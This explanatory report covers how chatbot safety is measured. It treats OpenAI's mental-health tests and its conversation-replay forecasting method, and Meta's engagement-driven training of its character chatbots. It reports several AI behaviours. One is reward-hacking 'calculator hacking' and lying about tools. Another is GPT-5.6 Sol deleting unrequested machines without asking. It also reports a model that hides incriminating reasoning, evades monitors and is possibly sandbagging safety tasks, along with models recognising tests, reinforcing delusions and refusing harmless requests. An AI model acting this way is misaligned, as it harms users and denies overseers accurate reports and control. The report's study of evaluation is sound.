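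In September 2026, OpenAI extended its testing beyond emergencies. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test developed with more than 80 licensed specialists. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the test has 1,215 synthetic conversations, just over half of them about non-acute problems. Two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. The specialists gave each good or bad behaviour between −10 and 10 points according to its clinical importance. Newer models did better than older ones but still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency.

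OpenAI designed this test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results, so Diario TI cautions against reading the scores as independent clinical validation. The mix of topics also doesn't match how often they come up in ChatGPT. But a dedicated test avoids a problem with broader ones, which can contain too few conversations on a specific topic. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) examined 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test, and found that only 0.9% concerned psychosis. That is about three conversations, too few to affect an overall score or measure performance on psychosis.

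According to OpenAI's latest figures, its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The figures come from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

### Tests by other researchers

Outside researchers have found similar progress, although they tested later models and not the October 2025 update. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) used chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers gave these to different models and graded the next reply. GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of cases, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. When users wrote about harming themselves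 or others, GPT-5.4 discouraged it 63.2% of the time. The chatbots in the original conversations had done so 25% of the time, but the researchers had selected those conversations for being harmful.

Longer conversation histories made some results worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations. The results do not necessarily conflict, because OpenAI's published comparison covered requests for self-harm instructions, and a model can refuse to give instructions but still fail to discourage the person. GPT-5.4 also almost never encouraged or assisted harm in the test by Moore and colleagues.

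The study involved eighteen people, who cannot represent all users in distress, and its automated grader agreed with human labels only 77.9% of the time. The test also leaves out ChatGPT's memory and other product features. OpenAI and Google helped fund the work.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran a larger test in 2026 with simulated users. It generated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions from several developers, and more than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the 14 behaviours it measured. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but they reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and two other older models. The consumer chatbots showed banners with crisis resources but were otherwise not generally safer than the same models accessed through developer interfaces.

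The remaining failures often involved practical tasks. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), a model might urge someone to seek support and still help write a farewell note in the same reply. A grader that checks only for a hotline number would pass that reply. OpenAI told Axios that the results showed "encouraging progress" and that it was doing more work. The company had given Transluce access and anonymised patterns from real chats. This made the simulated users more realistic, but it also made the test partly dependent on a company it was evaluating.

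Researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London also reported better behaviour from a newer OpenAI model when they tested five models with a simulated user who showed symptoms of psychosis. GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and refused to draft a delusional letter, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*.

Simulated users may not express as much distress as their designers intend. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the suicide risk of simulated users in the VERA-MH test. The ratings matched the intended level in 71.6% of 208 cases, and 53 of the 59 that didn't match were too low. A test may therefore contain fewer recognisable emergencies than intended.

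Results for teenagers are less encouraging. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the promised protections did not work as described.

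### Lawsuits and medical records

IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that by June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding. In one newer case, the mother of Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times and that OpenAI never intervened. In another, Michael Lines alleges that GPT-4o reinforced his delusions during a manic episode although he had repeatedly mentioned his medication for bipolar disorder. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately comment on his claims. The company has said that it trains its models to direct people towards help when they express an intent to harm themselves. It retired GPT-4o in February 2026.

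A more recent case concerns events after the October update. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death over three months. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they also say that OpenAI alerted nobody after he asked directly about ending his life. OpenAI announced its safety summaries about three weeks after his death. These are allegations, and a single case cannot show how often the safeguards fail. If the allegations are accurate, the risk built up gradually, and OpenAI's October 2025 tests only partly covered that kind of risk.

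In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the medical records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at one US medical centre. They identified 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use. For 17 of them, it was a first psychotic episode, and 24 of the 28 cases were recorded after the release of GPT-4o.

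The researchers say their estimate is similar to OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The similarity is weak support, because the figures measure different things. OpenAI counts possible signs of psychosis or mania in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT made them worse. The medical study counts patients over more than three years, and only if staff noted the chatbot use. It cannot show that chatbots caused the symptoms or whether cases became less common after OpenAI's updates. Bergson and colleagues call for studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs.

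## Forecasting failures by replaying real conversations

OpenAI built its tests for users in distress from deliberately hard cases, so the scores don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. Monitoring production traffic can measure this, but only after users have received the bad answers. In June 2026, OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, a method meant to estimate failure rates before release. It takes real conversations with an older model, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts the failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested it on several versions of GPT-5 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Two of them, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier run the experiments in which models trained on simulated users' ratings learned to manipulate those users.

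### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw a random sample of recent user messages and cut each conversation off right after the sampled message, which removes the old model's reply. The candidate model then writes a new reply in a setting as close as possible to the live product. If the pharmacy in the earlier example did this, the new chatbot would receive the mother's question about fever syrup exactly as she typed it. The engineers would see what dose it gave without any parent acting on the answer.

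An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their taxonomy, write a grader prompt for each category and freeze the prompts. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same grader on live conversations and compare the share it flags with the forecast. They also check the live traffic for important kinds of failure missing from the taxonomy.

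People choose the categories, write the grader prompts and decide whether to release the model, but they do not label the conversations. In the study, GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply, both simulated and live. The published rates are based on its raw labels, without the usual corrections for grader errors.

A successful forecast shows only that the grader flagged live and simulated replies at about the same rate. Suppose 40 in 100,000 replies contain a certain failure and the grader catches half of them in both samples. The forecast and the live measurement would match at 20 in 100,000, but both would be half the true rate. Graders can also be too strict. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score on hateful content to requests for translations of offensive text, which its rules allow. Staff found this by investigating the score, and comparing forecast and live rates would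 not have revealed it.

### What the researchers predicted for GPT-5.4

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. All used the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool.

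Software removed identifying details from the conversations, which came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, traffic from developers' own applications and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those uses.

For the earlier models, the researchers made their forecasts after the live results existed. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but these came too late to help OpenAI decide whether to release the model.

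The team's two main registered claims were that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming no change from GPT-5.2, and more accurate than estimates from OpenAI's hard prompts, which the company already used in launch decisions. To convert scores on hard prompts into failure rates, the researchers used the relationship between the two in three earlier models.

The table shows how many categories the simulation predicted better than each alternative. The *p*-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the simulation were no better.

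| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before the team saw the results | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the team saw the results | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

None of the three versions supports the first claim. The second claim has some support, but only after the change to the simulation. The final correction fixed a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates and a copying error in one of GPT-5.2's live rates. Both fixes made the simulation look worse by comparison. Williams and colleagues say the final *p* of 0.047 should not count as confirmation, because the fixes came after they had seen the results.

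The forecasts themselves varied widely in quality. These are some of the best and worst, as cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it indicated were untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
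| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the live rate. The other five were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

The scoring rule helps explain why the simulation did not beat "no change". If *f* is the forecast rate and *r* the live rate, the score for a category is

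−[*r* log *f* + (1 − *r*) log(1 − *f*)]

A lower score is better. The scoring rule penalises the same proportional error more heavily when the failure is common. The forecast for untrue facts was 2.5 times too low, and it therefore received a larger penalty than the forecast for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. Without the untrue facts category, the average would have favoured the simulation. The overall result depends heavily on a few common failures, so it doesn't show that the simulation is useless for the rest.

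### When failure rates changed sharply

The simulation predicted whether the live rate of disallowed content would rise or fall more accurately than the hard prompts did. The comparison covered the nine categories that had matching hard prompts, across three changes of model, for a total of 27 cases. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

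Nine of the 13 cases came from the earlier models, whose results the researchers already had. In the four cases from GPT-5.4, the simulation was right every time and the hard prompts were right twice.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test could not show any change, and the researchers counted this as a wrong prediction. Excluding extremism, the simulation's predictions were right in 9 of 10 cases and those from the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Replacing prompts that every model passes would probably narrow the gap between the methods.

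The researchers made a similar comparison for the size of GPT-5.4's rates. Where rates had changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation was closer than "no change" in 8 of 11 categories and closer than the hard prompts in all four they could compare. Where rates had changed less, it was closer than "no change" in only 3 of 9 categories and closer than the hard prompts in only 2 of 5. The 8-of-11 result is partly circular, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least 1.5 times in a category chosen for changing that much. A release team also can't know in advance which categories will change that much.

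OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reasonably argues that large changes matter most for safety, but it omits the failed test against "no change". The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported a 92% success rate without saying that this meant 12 of 13 cases.

### Calculator hacking

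Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaved as if it had searched the web. OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers intended. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misaligned behaviour that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study.

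When the researchers replayed GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1, the automated audit found the behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release, even though it did not appear in the original conversations and no existing test measured it. This is the best evidence that replay can find unexpected failures. But the evidence covers only one failure, which was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

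The same failure produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, well below GPT-5.2's live rate of 11.0, but GPT-5.4's live rate was 35.2. In a sample of 700,000 replies, the forecast implied about 12 cases and the live rate about 250. If OpenAI had relied on the simulation, it might have concluded that the problem was almost solved. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have underestimated the rate by a factor of about 3, compared with about 20 for the simulation.

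The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no further kinds of misaligned behaviour. Williams and colleagues had predicted that there would be no new kinds occurring in at least about one in 35,000 replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain 20 cases on average, with only a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. Their conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten or more times, which the calculator case supports but cannot prove.

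### Two ways a simulation can go wrong

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations change after the release. The researchers separated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. The prompts and the model were the same as in live use, so any difference from live results came from the environment or from chance. They measured the effect of the prompts by comparing this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations.

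Suppose a new model fails 30 times per 100,000 replies in live use. Replaying its own conversations gives 10 failures per 100,000, and replaying the old model's gives 15. The environment cuts the estimate to a third of the true rate, while the older prompts raise it by half. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast is half the true rate.

In the real study, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this. The result is more encouraging than if changes in user behavior had caused most of the largest errors, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't reverse those changes.

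Changes in the prompts still matter. The median variation in failure rates while a single model was in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. This suggests that developers should replay the most recent conversations rather than a sample from several months, which is what the study used.

### Whether the model recognises a test

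OpenAI has reported that models' awareness of being tested has influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Tests that replay real conversations should be harder to recognise, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this by having GPT-5.2 respond to live conversations, simulated ones and six groups of traditional tests. A separate instance of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation came from real use, and monitors searched the model's reasoning for any suggestion that it was being tested.

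| Sign of awareness | Live use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The separate instance classified it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The reasoning considered grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. Some live conversations also looked like tests, often because users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. A monitor rated how much the model's reasoning about being tested influenced its decisions. The average rating was 50.5 out of 100 in one group of traditional tests, which looks for scheming, and 0.05 in the simulation.

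These results show that replay avoids a serious problem with artificial tests, but not that it is better than OpenAI's hard prompts, which also come from real conversations and were not in the comparison. The averages come mostly from harmless conversations, so a model could still suspect a test more often in the rare cases where someone asks for something dangerous.

### Replaying work that uses tools

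Replay is harder when a model can act on other systems. A coding agent might make hundreds of tool calls to read files, run programs and send network requests. The files may have changed by the time of the replay. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage researchers want to predict.

They therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They tested this method on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the replay, GPT-5.5 took over, and another instance of GPT-5.4 supplied the tools' responses. This instance had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only connections to network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the real output.

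To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. With all of them, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This shows that the judge could no longer tell them apart, though a more capable one might. The researchers had also improved the simulator over eight rounds using the same kind of judge, so the result may partly reflect that judge's blind spots. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, and its rates of misbehaviour matched those in real use to roughly within the margin of error. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

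### A version for outside researchers

Outsiders without access to ChatGPT's private conversations can replay public ones. WildChat contains about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication and received free access to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

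*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the live rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones but often too imprecise to show whether a failure's rate has doubled. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to its rate in live use.

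The estimates had errors about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than in the rest. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Such conversations contain little of the work people now give to agents.

Researchers can also use public data to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll had each of 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models in the same order.

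Sheahan and Carroll say they do not know which of two explanations for this agreement is right: WildChat may reveal a general tendency that also affects high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults such as weak refusals and invented facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they used o3 as the judge, but o3 is also from OpenAI and could have the same bias. A judge from another developer would be a better check.

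No independent group appears to have replicated the forecasts for ChatGPT. Outsiders can repeat the WildChat procedure, but only OpenAI can compare the results with its live traffic. Outsiders without early access also can't run the procedure before a model's release, when a forecast would be most useful.

### Use in later releases

OpenAI included experimental estimates from replayed conversations in the system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the method more systematically for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. It compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of GPT-5.5, so that errors affecting both partly cancel. To check the environment, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

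The simulation predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It also predicted about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. It found no calculator hacking or new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI judged that the increase in sexual content did not materially change the risk and released the model. Some of the predicted changes may be chance, because the significance test can wrongly flag up to one in ten unchanged categories and was not corrected for testing many categories at once.

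The results on hard prompts differed from those of the simulation. The share of acceptable answers about sexual content was almost unchanged, at 94.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.8% for Sol. On gore, the share fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, but gore was not among the significant changes in the simulation. Both results can be correct, since a model can become worse at rare, difficult requests without failing much more often overall. Failure rates for Sol in live use would show whether the simulation was accurate about ordinary requests.

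OpenAI could not make that comparison for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since that model's system card for the old forecasts to be comparable with the live rates. The first forecasts after the GPT-5.4 study therefore went unchecked. The company says it will prioritize such checks for future system cards. To do so, it will have to keep the old graders and settings until it has measured the live traffic.

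The GPT-5.6 card also reports a replay of coding tasks inside OpenAI. Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking.

Monitoring of internal use showed increases similar in size to those in the simulation. This gives the method some support, but it is a weaker test than a true forecast because some of the replayed sessions came from a nearly finished version of Sol. In the test of realism, the simulated sessions won 42% of comparisons, compared with 49.5% in the earlier study. The difference may be because the newer judge, Sol itself, was better at spotting simulated sessions.

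### Rare disasters and new features

OpenAI says the method cannot measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for rarer harms.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and then weighting the results, as Pinterest does. OpenAI has since introduced LASER on its *Alignment Research Blog*, a sampling method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating. Such methods can find more failures among the conversations a company already has, but they cannot produce situations that no user has yet created.

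New features cause this problem. If the pharmacy let users photograph medicine labels, its old conversations would contain no photographs, so a replay could not show how often the chatbot would misread them. A more capable model can also cause it, even without new features, because people start to trust the model with different tasks. Developers need artificial tests or a small staged rollout for these uses until they have enough new conversations to replay.

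Replay also regenerates only one reply. A model that flatters users may change what they say next, but the simulation stops before they respond. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve average accuracy, but a harm that builds up over weeks could behave differently. With GPT-4o's April 2025 update, which flattered users, replay might have revealed excessive praise in single answers but not its effect on users over time.

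### When graders can't trust the reasoning

The categories for misaligned behaviour depend on a grader that reads the model's chain of thought. One category applies only when a model states something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is false. If a new model no longer writes this in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model makes things up just as much.

Williams and colleagues tested how much their graders relied on seeing the model's reasoning by hiding it from them in the WildChat experiment. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In the larger WildChat study, estimates of concealed uncertainty became about three times less accurate. Graders can therefore detect many failures from a model's answers and tool calls alone, but not all. The experiment can't show what happens when a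 grader trusts misleading reasoning.

This became a practical concern with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when instructed to try.

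Some of the reduction could therefore come from failures that the monitor no longer catches. If both models misbehaved in 100 of 100,000 tasks and the monitor caught 80 of Sol's cases but only 40 of Astra's, Astra would appear twice as safe. Astra also respected security limits better in OpenAI's other tests, so a real improvement is plausible, but the number of flags alone cannot establish it. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately underperforming on safety tasks it dislikes.

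Checking the forecast after release would not show whether it was accurate, because the same monitor would miss the same failures in live use. For coding tasks, investigators can compare the model's account of its work with records the model does not write, such as logs of the files it changed and the credentials it used. They can also have people examine a random sample of the tasks the monitor passed.

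## Meta's social chatbots over fifteen versions

Meta built its loop mainly to make people talk to its chatbots more, whereas Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic ran the loops described so far to find and reduce failures. *CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta's researchers published in March 2026, covers the models behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and all its measurements are Meta's own. Users create a character by giving it a name, traits and instructions, and can share it with others. Meta finished fifteen versions of the model between March 2024 and March 2025. It tested the first seven mostly inside the company, opened the service to the public on 29 July 2024, and then released the other eight to users.

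### From one version to the next

Each round starts with conversations from the version in use. Software removes those that fail privacy and safety checks, drops near-duplicates and adjusts the mix so that, for example, no character supplies more than 3% of the sample. Annotators then read these conversations, or chat with a character themselves, and choose the more engaging of two replies. They also mark needless refusals and repetitive phrasing, and rewrite poor replies.

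Meta uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. If *d* is the score of the reply that the annotator chose minus the score of the other one, the reward model's probability for the annotator's choice is

1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Meta also trains smaller models on users' behaviour to predict things like whether a user will write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.

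Meta then uses the scores to train a new chat model built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. For each prompt from recent traffic, a candidate model generates several replies, and the highest-scoring one becomes a training example if it passes a threshold. The developers train the new model on these and other examples, make small corrections for urgent safety and style problems, and then apply reinforcement learning using the reward model's scores.

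Meta uses offline tests to select the version to release. These include public benchmarks, comparisons with the previous version, and counts of faults such as needless refusals. Finally, it runs a seven-day A/B test, usually sending about 10% of traffic to the new version and another 10% to the current one.

### Engagement as the target

The A/B test measures two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the share of days a person used the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who used the characters at least once. Meta reports both as the percentage difference between the two groups.

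Depth alone can be misleading because it leaves out people who stop. Suppose 80 people send 10 messages a week and 20 people send 100, for an average of 28. If 40 of the lighter users leave, the average among the rest is 40. Depth has risen by 43% although nobody sends more messages. The loss would show up as a fall in breadth.

Neither measure distinguishes benefit from dependence. Both rise when someone starts talking to a character every night instead of seeing friends. That change would count as progress in Meta's A/B test, although OpenAI's taxonomy for ChatGPT classifies an attachment that harms a user's relationships as a failure.

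Meta treats safety as a set of limits on this target. It took its safety standards from Llama 3.1 and added safety examples to the training data. Classifiers check each character when a user creates or changes it, and block unsafe messages and replies during conversations. People review characters that users report or that the software cannot classify with confidence. A new version reaches users only after it passes an automated evaluation and a red-team review. The researchers do not publish the pass mark or the results, or say whether any version failed.

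### What the eight releases achieved

The table compares each released version's engagement with that of the version then in use. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the previous version's.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Wins, reward model trained on user traffic | Wins, reward model trained on internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
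| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions raised both breadth and depth of engagement. Version 8 did not raise breadth and version 12 did not raise depth, so Meta's summary that seven of the eight versions raised engagement is true of each measure separately. In four of the six versions that raised both, the 95% confidence intervals for both gains exclude zero. Some of the gains came from new features. Image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7% in version 9, about all of that version's breadth gain.

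The models became much better at staying in character. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions, as measured by an automated grader, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. The full results contain no later figures, so the measured improvement came almost entirely before the public launch. A reply counts as a violation if it has the wrong tone or refuses a suitable topic. The rate does not measure safety, because a character that followed a harmful instruction would pass.

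On internal conversations, the rate of false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request, rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 23.6% in version 6 and 14.6% by version 15. On user conversations, it fell from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. These figures come from the full results at the end of *CharacterFlywheel*. The main text gives different figures, including a fall to under 5% on user conversations, and seems to attach several percentages to the wrong measures. For example, the 238.5% change it reports for emojis is exactly the increase in replies containing lists, from 3.9% to 13.2%.

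Meta's researchers aimed to reduce both safety violations and false refusals, but the paper reports results only for false refusals and gives no rate of harmful outputs for any version. This makes the refusal figures hard to interpret, because a model can refuse fewer harmless requests either by recognising them better or by refusing less of everything. When Microsoft tested Phi-3, it published refusal rates for both safe and unsafe prompts, so readers could see the trade-off each model made between them.

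### Version 12 and the reward model's blind spots

Version 12 had the best score from the reward model trained on user traffic and the worst engagement results. That reward model rated version 12's replies higher 70.7% of the time. The reward model trained on internal traffic, which comes from contractors and specialists who test the characters, did so only 43.7% of the time. When users received version 12, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and engagement breadth hardly changed.

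The researchers blame over-optimisation, which means training a model so hard on a reward model's scores that it exploits the errors in them. In an invented example, ordinary replies are worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and the reward model scores them to within 0.05. Unusual replies are worth only 0.2, but annotators have seen few of them, so the reward model's scores for them can be wrong by up to 0.6 either way. The best ordinary reply can then score at most 0.65, while some unusual ones score 0.8. Light training mostly improves the ordinary replies, but heavier training moves the model towards the overrated unusual ones, so the score keeps rising while the conversations get worse.

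A rough calculation suggests that the errors favoured version 12. A reward model trained that month agreed with annotators on 72.5% of pairs. If its errors had favoured the old and new versions equally, a 70.7% win rate would mean annotators preferred version 12 in 96% of comparisons ((0.707 − 0.275) / (0.725 − 0.275)). Such a large lead is hard to believe for a version that people used less.

Meta then set a ceiling of 65% on the reward model's win rate, with an ideal of 60%. It also treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning. The researchers say that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limits, but version 14 reached 68.1% with the reward model trained on user traffic, and it had the largest gain in breadth of any release. Version 11 was also above 65% and did very well. The gap between the reward models distinguishes the failed release, version 12, more clearly. The gap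 was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other release, though one failure is too little evidence to set a reliable threshold.

The failure also contributed to Meta's decision to keep its models of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning and use them only to help select training examples. Thumbs-up data had already helped cause the problems with GPT-4o, and Meta found other problems with such signals. Users rarely rate a clarifying question but often rate the final answer, so a model trained on ratings learns to give long answers instead of asking questions. The balance of positive and negative signals also differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by identifying the activity rather than the quality of the reply.

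Correcting the reward model does not always remove an unwanted behavior. In one experiment, the researchers deleted all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model imitates the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Meta now also cleans up the conversations it trains on. The experiment covered only emojis, but a character might pick up a romantic or despairing tone from a conversation in the same way.

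### How quickly a reward model ages

Meta added new annotations every few weeks and retrained the reward model on everything it had collected. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators about replies to existing conversations in each batch from late 2024. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
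|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2% on the next, less than four weeks later. On conversations that annotators held with the characters, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. Meta released version 10 between the two batches, so the October annotators were probably comparing kinds of reply that were not in the September model's training data.

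An outdated reward model can hide a real improvement. Suppose annotators would prefer a new version in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that is right 72.5% of the time, with errors that favour neither version, would show a win rate of 54.5%. One that is right 57.2% of the time would show 51.4%, which a team could easily dismiss as chance.

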